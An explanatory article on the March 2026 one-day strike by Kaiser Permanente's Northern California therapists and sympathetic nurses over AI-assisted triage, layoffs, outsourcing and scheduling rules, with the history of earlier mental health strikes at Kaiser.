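# The March 2026 Kaiser Permanente mental health strike over artificial intelligence

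## Kaiser Permanente, its therapists and the dispute in outline

On March 18, 2026, about 2,400 therapists at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California went on strike for 24 hours. Their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), said Kaiser was using new technology "to replace their work" and was lowering the standard of care. More than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them for the day. In a message to the therapists two days earlier, Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the idea that it meant to replace them with artificial intelligence (AI) "categorically untrue" and pointed out that it had been hiring more of them.

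The strike took place during contract talks that had begun in July 2025. The old contract expired at the end of September, and by mid-March the two sides had met 29 times without agreeing. They disagreed about AI, but also about layoffs, sending patients to outside companies, and how much of the working day therapists should have for notes and messages. The strike did not settle these disputes, and the two sides scheduled mediation for August 11 to 14, according to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026). By early September, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care, as Gokhale (2026) reported in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*.

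### An insurer that also provides the care

In most American health care, an insurer collects premiums, and independent doctors and hospitals bill it for each service. Kaiser both insures its members and provides their care. Kaiser Permanente (2026) describes itself as three connected parts. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan enrolls members, collects their premiums and manages the financial risk. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals owns the hospitals and other medical buildings. The Permanente Medical Groups, one in each region, provide the care, hire and manage the clinical staff, and contract only with Kaiser's health plan. The plan and the hospital organization are nonprofits, while the medical groups are for-profit (Kaiser Permanente, 2019). Kaiser sends the therapists messages about their contract on behalf of two personnel executives, one from the plan and hospitals and one from the Northern California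 medical group.

Kaiser collects its money in advance, as a premium for each member. In 2025 the city of San Francisco, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees, according to KQED's *'Unacceptable': San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser's Approach to AI in Mental Health*. That is about $13,000 per person. An independent practice earns income from each hour of therapy, but Kaiser receives no further payment from an insurer for that hour, so it is mostly a cost.

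Kaiser presents this as a strength. Its doctors are salaried, so they have no reason to order unnecessary treatment, and because Kaiser will have to pay for its members' illnesses, it has good reason to prevent them. It also wants members to stay, which gives it a reason to treat them promptly. But Kaiser also saves money, at least in the short run, when it can deal with a patient using less of a clinician's time, and much of the therapists' suspicion starts there. They can point to the more than $231 million that Kaiser has agreed to pay since 2023 in settlements with state and federal regulators over access to behavioral health care. The payment model alone does not show which of the two incentives is stronger in mental health.

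At the end of September 2026, Kaiser had 4.7 million members, 21 hospitals and about 90,700 employees in Northern California, plus nearly 10,000 physicians, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Fast facts*. It had 12.8 million members nationally. Three quarters of them live in California, where Kaiser is the largest private employer, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Our impact*. The striking therapists make up less than 3 percent of Kaiser's Northern California employees. There is roughly one of them for every 2,000 members there, though Kaiser also sends some patients to outside therapists.

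### The therapists and the two unions

Both sides put the number of therapists at about 2,400. Kaiser Permanente (2025) calls them its "mental health and addiction medicine professionals". They include psychologists, social workers, marriage and family therapists and chemical dependency counselors, the professions CBS News listed in *Kaiser mental health clinicians set to strike Monday* when the same group went on strike in 2022. They are not physicians. They provide therapy, treat addiction, write notes and answer patients' messages between visits.

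Some of the therapists used to do triage, the first assessment of a new patient, which decides how urgently the patient needs care and of what kind. The strike was formally about this work. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) described the old arrangement in a complaint to regulators in July 2026. Until Kaiser changed the system in late 2023 and early 2024, a new patient who phoned for mental health care in Northern California spoke to a licensed therapist with special training in triage. In many areas Kaiser hired people only for this work, under the title "Triage Clinician". New triage clinicians spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague take calls, then took calls while the colleague listened, and generally needed about a year to become fully competent.

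A call usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist took a short history, asked about the risk of self-harm or harm to others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step, which could be the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours, an ordinary appointment within 10 business days, or a referral to a specialty such as addiction medicine. Therapists also listened for things a form cannot record. At a San Francisco hearing in July 2026, they mentioned tone of voice, the Piedmont Exedra reported. This account comes from the union and the therapists, who have an interest in making the old system look good. But it is specific, and Kaiser's own job description for a triage psychologist, which NUHW attached to its complaint, lists screening and assessment among the duties.

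NUHW has about 19,000 members in California and Hawaii, including more than 4,700 mental health workers at Kaiser in California. Slightly over half of those workers are in Northern California. Those in Southern California reached a separate contract with Kaiser in 2025, which includes a sentence saying that new technology is meant to assist therapists and not to replace them. Kaiser has refused to put the same sentence in the northern contract, and much of the argument about AI is over its reasons for refusing.

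The nurses belong to the California Nurses Association (CNA), a much bigger union with more than 100,000 members in the state. CNA is an affiliate of National Nurses United, which announced the nurses' part in the strike in *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18*. In a sympathy strike, workers with no dispute of their own at issue stop work to support others who do. CNA and a smaller union of building engineers that also joined both had contracts in force with Kaiser at the time, according to LACERA's *Kaiser Permanente One-Day Strike Expected to Affect Northern California Locations*, a notice from a Los Angeles County retirement agency. The nurses shared the therapists' worry about AI, which CNA gave as one of its reasons for joining.

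NUHW called the strike an unfair labor practice strike. An unfair labor practice is conduct by an employer or a union that US labor law forbids, such as an employer changing working conditions without bargaining first. NUHW had filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such cases, accusing Kaiser of overhauling triage unilaterally. Filing a charge does not establish that the employer broke the law.

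### Three meanings of "replacing therapists with AI"

Part of the disagreement is about the terms "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence." An algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns answers into a result, and it can be very simple. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has nine questions about the past two weeks. Each answer scores zero to three points, and the total gives the severity: 9 counts as mild depression and 10 as moderate. Artificial intelligence is a looser term for software that does things people ordinarily need judgment or language to do. Most software now called AI learned its behavior from large amounts of data, whereas a scoring rule follows steps that somebody wrote down. Chatbots are AI in this sense, and so are recording tools, which record an appointment and draft the clinician's notes from it.

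Kaiser's E-visit, an online questionnaire for patients with anxiety or depression, is harder to classify. On the eve of the strike, the National Union of Healthcare Workers called the technology behind it "a form of artificial intelligence" in *Kaiser mental health strike to start at 6am Wednesday March 18* (2026). In its complaint four months later, the union referred mostly to an automated algorithm. Carolyn Staehle, a Kaiser therapist in San Francisco, said before the strike that Kaiser would not reveal what technology the questionnaire used, and that whatever Kaiser called it, "it's not a human being". Her argument hardly depends on the label, but Kaiser's denial depends on it heavily, because Kaiser's assurance is that *AI* does not make care decisions. If the E-visit only adds up points, that assurance can be accurate while software still directs the patient to the next step.

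"Replacing" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that software takes over a task therapists used to do. The clearest example is the E-visit, which gives a recommendation to patients who might once have talked to a triage therapist. Kaiser calls it "an additional path to getting care". Recording tools take over some of the note-writing. In *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist's Job?*, a KQED podcast episode made during the negotiations, the host listed intake among the roles that AI had already taken at Kaiser but added that Kaiser had no therapist chatbot. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Kaiser's intake department and a member of the union's bargaining team, said in the same episode that many members feared one would come.

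In *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025), the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) said that Kaiser had replaced its triage therapists with telephone service representatives, who have no clinical license, ask scripted questions and use an algorithm to decide when the caller should see a therapist. According to NUHW, the job generally requires only a high school diploma, so it presumably pays less than a licensed therapist's job. Kaiser describes these employees as clerical staff who make appointments and are trained to pass emergencies to clinicians. Calling the change a replacement by AI stretches the term, because patients still talk to a person, although an algorithm may well be used in the calls. It looks more like an old kind of labor dispute, over whether an employer may give skilled work to less qualified people.

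The dispute is also about jobs. Kaiser says it has 25 percent more licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California than five years ago and has never had a reduction in force among them there. The union fears future layoffs. When its negotiators asked whether Kaiser's position on the AI sentence foreshadowed them, Kaiser's officials answered, by NUHW's account, that they wanted "flexibility". AI is only one possible cause of layoffs. NUHW says Kaiser wants the power to lay off therapists so that it can send more patients to outside companies, which could happen without any new software at Kaiser. Experts at the San Francisco hearing suggested that AI could still be involved indirectly because some of those companies might use chatbots, which Kaiser also denies.

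Kaiser could hire more therapists every year and still have handed most of its triage to software and clerks, and it could lay therapists off without automating anything. Its hiring figures, even if entirely right, therefore do not refute the complaint about triage, and the change in triage does not show that Kaiser plans layoffs.

Public statements have often blurred these meanings. NUHW's first strike announcement said that "most patients" now answer yes-or-no prompts while "telephone operators and artificial intelligence decide the next step". By the eve of the strike, the union more carefully said "many patients" and described the phone screening and the online questionnaire as alternatives. It also distinguished between replacing "work done by therapists" and replacing "therapists themselves", though it accused Kaiser of preparing for both. News coverage was sometimes less careful. Insurance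 Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026) opened with concerns that Kaiser "is replacing therapists", then explained a few lines later that Kaiser did not use AI for therapy and that the union feared the technology would become good enough to tempt Kaiser to do so. *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern* (Chatterjee, NPR, 2026) said the disagreement was about the "future role of AI". *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) attributed delays and missed diagnoses to the combination of fewer triage staff and more AI-powered systems, without saying how much each contributed.

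In its March 16 message, Kaiser answered the accusation about jobs with staffing figures and the accusation about software by saying that AI "does not replace human assessment". It did not mention the telephone service representatives, although they were at the center of the union's labor charge.

Each meaning calls for different evidence. Whether software has taken over a task depends on how the E-visit and the recording tools work in practice. The question about scripted staff depends on who answers the phone and what that person may decide, which the labor charge and the union's complaints address directly. Job losses would appear in staffing figures and layoff notices, and the contract proposals are the best guide to what Kaiser would be free to do later. Therapists' reports, trials of similar tools and regulators' findings bear mainly on a further question, whether patients get worse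 care when a therapist no longer does the work.

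## Earlier strikes by Kaiser's mental health workers

The one-day strike of 2026 was short by this workforce's standards. NUHW members at Kaiser had struck for a week in 2015, for five days in 2018 and again in 2019, for ten weeks in 2022, and for 196 days across 2024 and 2025. They complained that patients waited too long, that there were too few staff, and that their pay and pensions were worse than those of other Kaiser employees. Each round of bargaining also covered how much of the week therapists should spend outside appointments.

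Kaiser uses the term "indirect patient care time" for the time therapists spend writing notes, answering messages, planning treatment and contacting social service agencies. Since 2015, Kaiser has opposed increasing this time on largely the same grounds, that therapists are scarce and more time away from patients means fewer appointments. The union responds that patients also need this work done, and that therapists who have to do it through lunch or after hours eventually quit.

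### The first scheduling rules, 2015 to 2020

In January 2015 the union called a week-long strike of 2,600 psychologists, therapists and social workers across California. The workers wanted Kaiser to offer timely, good-quality care (Rodriguez, 2015, *Kaiser's 2,600 mental health workers strike in California*). They planned another strike for November 16 but called it off after reaching a three-year agreement (NUHW, *Kaiser mental health strike averted*). Darrell Steinberg, a former leader of the state senate, mediated the agreement and later helped end the strikes of 2022 and 2025.

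The agreement set a ratio of four appointments with returning patients to each appointment with a new one. Without such a rule, a clinic can see new patients quickly but then make them wait weeks for a second session, because the next new patients have taken the openings. If Kaiser missed the ratio for three months, it had to hire more clinicians, according to Labor Notes' *Kaiser Mental Health Clinicians Win Scheduling Ratios*. Kaiser complained that therapists spent only 60 percent of their time with patients, HMP Global Learning Network reported. Kaiser later said that the union had agreed in 2015 to an average of 75 percent.

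That contract expired at the end of September 2018. After 16 bargaining sessions, about 4,000 NUHW members struck for five days starting December 10. The group was larger than in 2026 because, according to NUHW (2018), it covered the whole state and included dietitians, audiologists and health educators. CNA nurses and Local 39 building engineers struck in sympathy, as they did in 2026. *Striking health workers demand parity for mental and physical healthcare*, in People's World, reported that the strikers wanted more treatment appointments and more therapists.

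Kaiser replied that the union's proposals would make access worse. It said NUHW wanted to reduce the 75 percent, which "would mean fewer appointments for our patients", and to stop Kaiser from using outside therapists during a shortage. Kaiser also said it had added more than 500 therapists in California since 2015, a 30 percent increase, and that most of its Northern California psychologists earned at least $138,000 and most of its social workers at least $111,000. The strike ended without a contract.

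About 4,000 workers struck again from December 16 to 20, 2019. They had planned to strike in November but postponed it after Kaiser's chief executive, Bernard Tyson, died, the San Fernando Valley Business Journal reported. In NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente mental health clinicians to kick-off 5-day strike Monday throughout California* (2019), a therapist said that a patient with a first appointment that day would wait until late March for the next. Kaiser asked the union to keep working with a mediator and said that a strike only put patients in the middle of bargaining, according to KPBS.

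New contracts in April 2020 gave everyone a raise of at least 5 percent and set up six months of talks between clinicians and managers about redesigning care, but NUHW (2020) admitted that the contracts "fell short of what members had hoped to achieve". According to Kaiser Permanente (2020), a new standard called for 85 percent of a therapist's time to be booked and 15 percent left for work between appointments. Kaiser also promised five return appointments for each new one, as fast as hiring allowed.

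The difference between 75 and 85 percent may overstate the extra burden on therapists, because the two figures probably measure different things: the older one counted time spent with patients, and the newer one counts time booked for them. Therapists can use the hour for notes when a patient cancels, but patients cancelled much less often after the pandemic moved therapy online.

### Ten weeks in Northern California, 2022

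In July 2022 the union's negotiators told members that, according to Kaiser data, a full-time therapist was seeing over three more patients a week than before the pandemic (Tegenkamp, 2022, *IBHS bargaining update*). The extra appointments took more than three hours a week and added notes and messages for three more patients. By Kaiser's figures, 377 people had left the bargaining unit within a year, a turnover of 17 percent. More than 80 percent of those who answered the union's exit surveys cited an unsustainable workload.

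The union wanted to raise the share of time between appointments from 15 to 22.5 percent, adding about half an hour a day. Kaiser offered 17 percent, or about eight minutes a day by Tegenkamp's calculation. Therapists also wanted the right to stop taking new patients when they had no return appointment free within two weeks, and sole control over scheduling a third of their return appointments, according to NUHW's *IBHS bargaining update*. Kaiser proposed using temporary agency therapists instead. It also wanted to ban sympathy strikes by NUHW's members.

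Just before the strike, Kaiser raised its offer to 18 percent, with pay increases of 4, 3 and 3 percent over three years and up to $6,300 in back pay if the union called the strike off. *NUHW declines KP's enhanced proposals* (Karys, 2022) said the union's demand for more would reduce Kaiser's ability to offer appointments while it was still trying to hire. More than 2,000 therapists walked out on August 15.

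In September Kaiser offered to hire support staff to take over duties that did not require a therapist's license, rather than give therapists more time away from patients, according to Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Sept. 8, 2022* (2022). The update also said that nearly half of the therapists were still working. Later that month the strikers voted on the 18 percent offer. In *KP-NUHW Bargaining*, Kaiser Permanente urged them to accept and warned that further time away from patients was "something we are unable to do". They rejected the offer. By the strike's seventh week, Kaiser said that 60 percent of its therapists had returned to work, HRD's *Strike heads into seventh week* reported.

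Kaiser's arithmetic was right. If the bookable part of the week falls from 85 to 80 percent, each therapist can see about 6 percent fewer patients, and Kaiser needs about 6 percent more therapists to compensate. But it was losing 17 percent of its therapists a year. If the extra time persuaded a little over a third of those leaving to stay, patients would lose no appointments. It is hard to say whether it would have, and exit surveys that a union runs during a contract fight are weak evidence.

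In October Kaiser agreed to 20 percent on the condition that therapists commit to seeing 30 patients a week, according to Shields and Pruitt's *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Week of Oct. 10*. The update's sample 40-hour week had 30 patients, 7.5 hours for work between appointments and 2.5 hours for meetings. The two sides then brought in Steinberg, by this time mayor of Sacramento, and reached a deal on October 18.

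NUHW's *IBHS Tentative Agreement* (2022) sets out the terms:

- Time between appointments rose from 15 to 20 percent for therapists in the psychiatry departments, and managers could no longer book patients into it.
- The ratio of one new to five returning patients stayed. Kaiser would count someone as a new patient after a year away instead of two, so that more of the people coming back after a long gap would use the appointments for new patients and leave the others free for those in treatment.
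- Five joint committees would study intake, crisis care and other subjects, and Kaiser had to carry out their recommendations and pay for them.
- Wages would rise by 4, 3, 3 and 3 percent, in a contract running to September 30, 2025.
- Kaiser dropped its proposed ban on sympathy strikes.

Therapists ratified the contract by 1,561 votes to 36, according to NUHW's *Northern California Kaiser therapists win major gains as strike concludes* (2022). The union said the change in time amounted to nearly two hours a week. It also announced that Kaiser had committed to hiring more therapists, though its summary of the terms gives no number. Children's first appointments would last 90 minutes instead of 60, but the terms guaranteed this for only five months while a committee studied the longer appointments. Kaiser said it was "very pleased at the outcome" and that the agreement protected patients'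 access to care, according to KQED's *Kaiser Mental Health Workers Approve New Contract, Ending 10-Week Strike* (2022).

The strikers gained little time beyond the offer they had turned down. Kaiser had already offered 18 percent, and if five points equal nearly two hours a week, the last two equal about 45 minutes. The union had accepted Kaiser's wage terms before the strike began. The bigger gains were probably the binding committees and the absence of the 30-patient commitment from the final terms.

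### 196 days in Southern California, 2024 to 2025

Kaiser's mental health workers in Southern California then asked for what their counterparts in Northern California had. Their contract expired at the end of September 2024, and on October 21 about 2,400 of them began an open-ended strike. They wanted seven hours a week for work between appointments, raises to bring their pay closer to that of other Kaiser staff, and the return of their pension.

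California Insider's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Workers Continue to Strike in California* (2024) reported the union's claim that Kaiser had one therapist for every 3,000 members in Southern California, compared with one for every 2,000 in Northern California. NUHW's *Nearly 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser Permanente will begin striking* (2024) used Kaiser's personnel data to report that a quarter of the 1,508 people hired since January 2021 had already left, most of them within a year, and that 40 therapists had moved to telehealth jobs with Kaiser in Northern California in the previous 12 months. Those 40 stayed with the same employer, but they gained higher pay and a pension as well as more time, so their moves do not show how much the time mattered.

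Kaiser said the union was demanding "more money for therapists to spend less time seeing patients". It calculated that full-time therapists would spend at least 19 hours a week, nearly half their time, away from patients, according to *Burned out mental health workers in California are walking off the job* (Dovarganes, 2024). That is far more than seven hours, presumably because Kaiser also counted other things, such as meetings and training. Kaiser had itself proposed six guaranteed hours, but then explained that these included all training, meetings and supervision, according to NUHW's *Bargaining update* (2024).

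The pension dispute was about a decade old. KFF Health News reported that Kaiser had ended the traditional pension for Southern California mental health staff hired after 2014, while most other Kaiser employees kept theirs. A traditional pension pays a set income in retirement, and the employer bears the investment risk. The newer staff had a 401(k), an individual investment account in which the employee bears that risk. NUHW calculated from Kaiser's data that restoring the pension would have cost an average of $2,025 more per full-time employee per year than the 401(k) between 2013 and 2022, but less in the last two of those years. If this is right, cost alone hardly explains why Kaiser resisted restoring the pension. NUHW said that Kaiser's managers could not explain it.

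The sides did not bargain between late October and mid-January. De Marco's *Kaiser mental health workers return after historic strike, citing gains and gaps* reports that eight workers later went on a five-day hunger strike and that Governor Gavin Newsom publicly urged a settlement. Steinberg returned as a mediator, this time with Mark Ghaly, a former state health secretary. The sides had a tentative agreement by May 4, 2025, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente and the National Union of Healthcare Workers Reach Tentative Agreement* (2025), and members ratified it by 1,937 votes to 31.

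| Issue | Before or early in the strike | Four-year contract of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Kaiser offered 18 percent over four years; the union asked for 30 percent over three | 20 percent over four years (5.5, 5.5, 5 and 4) and a $2,500 bonus |
| Time between appointments | The union asked for seven hours a week | Five hours guaranteed, with up to seven possible |
| Retirement | 401(k) for staff hired since 2015; the union wanted the traditional pension back | A cash balance plan from 2027 |

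In a cash balance plan, the employer pays into an account for each worker, 6 percent in this case, and guarantees a minimum return or payout. NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* called it safer than the 401(k) but less generous than the pension most Kaiser employees have. The union also failed to get the full seven hours or to close the pay gap with other Kaiser staff. It said therapists would still earn up to 50 percent less than comparable medical workers such as physical therapists.

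Kaiser Permanente's *New NUHW contract ratified* (2025) emphasized that the contract let Kaiser change how it delivered care and expand its outside network. Kaiser said it had provided 10 percent more visits during the strike, largely because of that network, which had more than 13,000 providers. Its statement, as quoted in Courthouse News' *SoCal Kaiser mental health workers vote to end six-month strike* (2025), added, "This success is part of the future way we will deliver care." The figure does not measure the quality of the visits, but if it is correct, Kaiser kept up its volume of appointments for six months without most of its own staff in the region. That gave therapists elsewhere a reason apart from AI to worry about outsourcing.

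### What was at stake again in 2026

The Northern California contract of 2022 was the next to expire. In August 2025 Kaiser proposed to eliminate the ratio of new to returning patients, reduce the time between appointments toward the Southern California level, and gain more discretion over its "model of care", or how it generally organizes treatment. Kaiser Permanente (2025) argued that it was now scheduling return appointments faster than regulators required, so the ratio was unnecessary and could itself cause delays.

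By April 2026 Kaiser was offering to keep the 20 percent but exclude hours in training and department meetings from the calculation. In *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table*, Sims and Smith (2026) called this closing a loophole and expected it to reduce therapists' time for other work slightly in most cases. They wrote that a therapist currently gets 12 minutes for other work for an hour-long meeting and would get none under the proposal. According to NUHW (2026), these proposals together would undo what therapists had won in 2022. On the picket line in March, Emma Olsen, a psychologist at Kaiser in Vallejo, said that they would make it much harder to answer patients' messages and keep proper records (People's World, *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care*, 2026).

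The southern contract was also useful to the union because it contained the sentence on AI. That sentence is the earliest clear sign of AI in the bargaining, but it attracted little notice at the time, and neither side mentioned it when announcing the contract. When the southern strike began, NUHW said it was striking over the pension, wages, staffing and workload. In May 2025 Sal Rosselli, the union's former president, complained that unlicensed clerical staff were handling intake calls in Northern California, but Courthouse News reported nothing from him about AI.

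*Busy day at the bargaining table for Kaiser Permanente and NUHW* (Sims and Smith, 2025) reports that both sides had proposals on new technology in the northern talks by November 2025. Four months later, NUHW listed AI first in its strike notice, above layoffs, outsourcing and the older scheduling rules. Most of what the union was defending dates from 2022 or earlier, so there is some truth to the view that AI was a topical name for an old dispute. But Kaiser changed its triage system only after the 2022 contract, so therapists could hardly have struck over that change earlier.

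AI also affects the older dispute over therapists' time. In 2022 Kaiser wanted support staff to take over therapists' lesser duties, and in 2026 Sims and Smith said that AI could help by "reducing administrative work". If software drafts the notes, Kaiser can argue that therapists need less time between appointments, though its April message did not say this.

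## The strike of March 18, 2026, and the nurses who joined it

### The vote and the notice

By late January 2026 the therapists had been without a contract for almost four months, and NUHW asked them to authorize a one-day strike. Voting ended on February 21. Two days later, the National Union of Healthcare Workers' *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026) announced that 92 percent had voted in favor. The San Francisco Chronicle story excerpted in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning* specified that this was 92 percent of those who voted. The union had given a vote count when members ratified the 2022 contract, but its strike announcement did not include one, so the share of all 2,400 therapists who backed the strike is unknown.

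About 31,000 Kaiser nurses and other staff in California and Hawaii, who belong to a different union, returned to work on February 24 after a four-week strike over wages and staffing.

NUHW's February announcement listed the union's objections to Kaiser's contract proposals, starting with the scheduling rules, then layoffs and outsourcing, and finally AI. Nine days later, the National Union of Healthcare Workers' *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026) announced the strike date and put AI first, with layoffs and scheduling at the end. Kaiser's proposals had probably not changed much in nine days, so the union seems to have reordered the list based on what it thought the public would notice. Both announcements gave the labor charge over triage as the strike's legal basis.

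A strike vote only allows a union's leaders to call a strike. Before a strike at a health care institution, federal law requires them to give the employer at least 10 days' written notice, a rule Kaiser Permanente (2018) cited after a CNA strike vote. The notice gives a hospital time to postpone non-urgent care and find replacements for essential staff. SEIU-UHW, another Kaiser union, told its members in *FACT SHEET Sympathy Strike Dec 17* (2021) that sympathy strikers must also give this notice.

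NUHW announced the strike date on March 4, two weeks in advance. CNA did not announce until around March 16 that its nurses would join. If CNA gave Kaiser the required 10 days' notice, Kaiser knew by March 8 that it might have to run its Northern California hospitals without most of their nurses.

The two sides met once more, on March 12, but exchanged no new proposals. In its March 16 message, Kaiser Permanente told the therapists that striking was a "personal decision" and asked them to confirm that they would come to work. The replies would have helped Kaiser estimate how many appointments it needed to move.

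### Pickets in five cities

Picketing began at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, March 18, outside Kaiser's medical centers in Oakland and Sacramento, and at 8 a.m. in Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa. The National Union of Healthcare Workers had scheduled all five picket lines to end at 2 p.m., but the strike ran until 6 the next morning. *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, a report by the local television station KTVU, gave the end time as 6 p.m., but both unions had announced a 24-hour strike.

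The labor-friendly People's World published the fullest account of the day, reported from the pickets in Oakland. Shortly before noon, hundreds of therapists, nurses and supporters marched down Broadway to Kaiser's headquarters. Matt Hannan, a psychologist in South San Francisco and a member of the union's bargaining committee, told them that Kaiser "won't give us language protecting our jobs from AI" and asked whether anyone there thought a bot was smarter than they were. Puneet Maharaj, CNA's executive director, promised to keep "hallucinogenic AI technology" from endangering patients, presumably referring to the false statements chatbots sometimes produce. Nikki Fortunato Bas, an Alameda County supervisor, spoke about human contact in care and attacked the Trump administration over health care and food programs. NUHW's president, Sophia Mendoza, spoke last and said members would hand out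 leaflets at the Oakland Marathon and at an event in San Francisco's Chase Center, so the union evidently did not expect the one-day strike to produce a contract.

On the picket lines, therapists talked about their working day as much as about software. Emma Olsen, the psychologist from Vallejo, told People's World that there was no evidence yet that AI could do a therapist's work, and that Kaiser would always look for a way to avoid hiring more therapists. In AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*, she said Kaiser wanted therapists to see patients "back to back to back". Carolyn Staehle, a crisis therapist who used to do triage, said the new screening sometimes sent her team people who were not in crisis, but she gave no numbers.

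Another therapist, Jess Metzinger, showed KTVU the Kaiser app that lets patients do their own first screening. It asked four questions about symptoms of anxiety and depression. Metzinger said the app had replaced a 15-minute call with a licensed therapist. She also said the Southern California contract allowed AI only for "documentation and other background tasks". The sentence NUHW quotes from that contract is weaker, since it only states an intention and doesn't list permitted tasks.

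Kaiser answered that the union was promoting a "false narrative". It told KTVU that it had doubled its mental health workforce in 10 years and that it wanted an agreement allowing technology that could support clinicians.

### Care during the strike, and the missing figures

Kaiser kept its facilities open. According to LACERA, it said it had contingency plans to keep the hospitals staffed but might have to reschedule some appointments, and it promised to contact the affected patients. It did not explain publicly who would stand in for the nurses, who were probably harder to replace than the therapists. Most therapy sessions can wait a day, and Kaiser had shown in Southern California that it could send many patients to outside therapists, but a hospital ward needs nurses at every hour, and California law sets a minimum number of them.

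Neither Kaiser nor the unions appear to have published figures on turnout or cancelled appointments. News reports that 2,400 therapists and 23,000 nurses went on strike relied on announcements the unions made beforehand, and 2,400 is the number of therapists NUHW represents. Some of these people will have gone to work, and many nurses would have had the day off anyway. During the ten-week strike of 2022, Kaiser published the share of therapists who were working, but it was then trying to persuade the rest to come back. It had no such reason to publish figures after a one-day strike, so the lack of figures in 2026 is little evidence of high or low turnout.

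A state investigation found that Kaiser cancelled 11,803 therapy appointments during the 2022 strike, according to the National Union of Healthcare Workers. No comparable count seems to exist for the March 18 strike, so it is impossible to say how much that strike disrupted care.

### Headlines about AI

Many headlines gave AI as the only reason for the strike. AP's headline said the therapists were striking "over AI concerns", and Insurance Journal used nearly the same words. The San Francisco Chronicle ran the headline "Kaiser Nurses Join Northern California Strike Over AI", and KFF Health News carried it in a news digest with a similar title, *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*.

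The therapists' complaints went beyond AI to include layoffs, outsourcing and the scheduling rules. Even their complaint about triage was partly about the telephone service representatives who had taken over the calls. The news stories were often better than their headlines. AP quoted Olsen on the time for notes, though it mistakenly called her a psychiatrist. KTVU explained the change in who answers the phone before discussing the app.

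The unions had encouraged this emphasis on AI. NUHW mentioned it in the first lines of its March announcements, and it was the only specific issue in CNA's. This got the unions attention but also made it easier for Kaiser to reply. Since Kaiser did not use AI for therapy, readers who had seen only the headline might reasonably have concluded that the strike was about something that had not happened. In its April message, Kaiser complained that "much was made of AI" on the day of the strike, although it had also addressed AI first in its own message before the strike.

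The union told KTVU that the dispute was not about pay, and it did not list pay among its reasons for striking. But the two sides had not yet agreed on pay. By early April, Kaiser was offering a 17.5 percent raise over four years and considering a wage counterproposal from the union, according to Sims and Smith.

### Why nurses with a contract could strike

CNA's members had ratified a four-year contract in December 2022, according to National Nurses United's *21,000 Northern California Kaiser nurses ratify new four-year contract*. The contract ran until August 31, 2026. Union contracts in the United States usually contain a no-strike clause, in which the union promises not to interrupt work while the contract lasts. Such a promise would seem to rule out joining another union's strike.

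Federal courts have read these clauses more narrowly. The National Labor Relations Act gives workers the right to strike in sympathy with others. A union can waive that right, but the waiver has to be "clear and unmistakable", as the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) explained to members of another Kaiser union in its *Statewide Strike Questions and Answers*. The leading case in California involved CNA. In August 1998 it told Children's Hospital in Oakland that nurses would hold a 24-hour sympathy strike, and the hospital sued, arguing that the no-strike clause in its contract barred the strike. Judge Reinhardt wrote the federal appeals court's opinion, which by NUHW's account held that a general clause that doesn't mention sympathy strikes does not prohibit them unless the employer can prove that both sides meant it to.

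Kaiser has gone to court before over a sympathy strike involving the same two unions. In September 2011, CNA nurses stopped work for 24 hours in support of NUHW, three weeks into a three-year contract that called for "no strikes, lockouts, or other stoppages or interruptions of work". Kaiser filed a grievance, CNA refused to process it, and Kaiser sued, according to California Healthline's *Kaiser Sues Calif. Nurses Union, Claiming Recent Strike Violated Contract*. Kaiser argued that the sympathy was a ruse and that CNA had struck for its own purposes. Judge Samuel Conte let the suit continue because the contract was unclear about whether Kaiser could take the matter to arbitration. He did not yet decide whether it had been a real sympathy strike, Courthouse News' *Kaiser Can Sue Nurses Over Sympathy Strike* reported.

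An employer in Kaiser's position can therefore try to prove either that the no-strike clause was meant to cover sympathy strikes or that the strikers were really pursuing their own dispute. Kaiser seems to doubt the first argument, since in 2022 it tried to add an explicit ban on sympathy strikes to NUHW's contract, which would have been unnecessary if the usual no-strike wording already covered them.

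The second argument was at least conceivable in 2026 because the nurses had their own dispute. In National Nurses United's announcement, CNA's president, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, spoke of solidarity and protections for patients and working people. Dolores Trujillo, a board member and nurse in Roseville, said that nurses would not stay silent while executives pushed "untested and potentially unsafe or ineffective A.I." on patients. On the day of the strike, Katy Roemer, a nurse in adult and family medicine, told AP that she wanted AI to be transparent and to let people do their jobs. She asked whether it would benefit patients and staff or only Kaiser's finances.

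Kaiser did not accuse CNA of breaking its contract in its March 16 message, the statement KTVU quoted or its April message. It directed little of its public reply at the nurses. In 2018, when CNA and the engineers announced sympathy strikes for NUHW, Kaiser had at least said in *Notices received for NUHW strike, CNA and Local 39 sympathy strikes* that it was "disappointed" after giving both unions generous contracts that year. Suing over a one-day strike in 2026 would have been slow and uncertain, and Kaiser was about to open contract talks with the same nurses.

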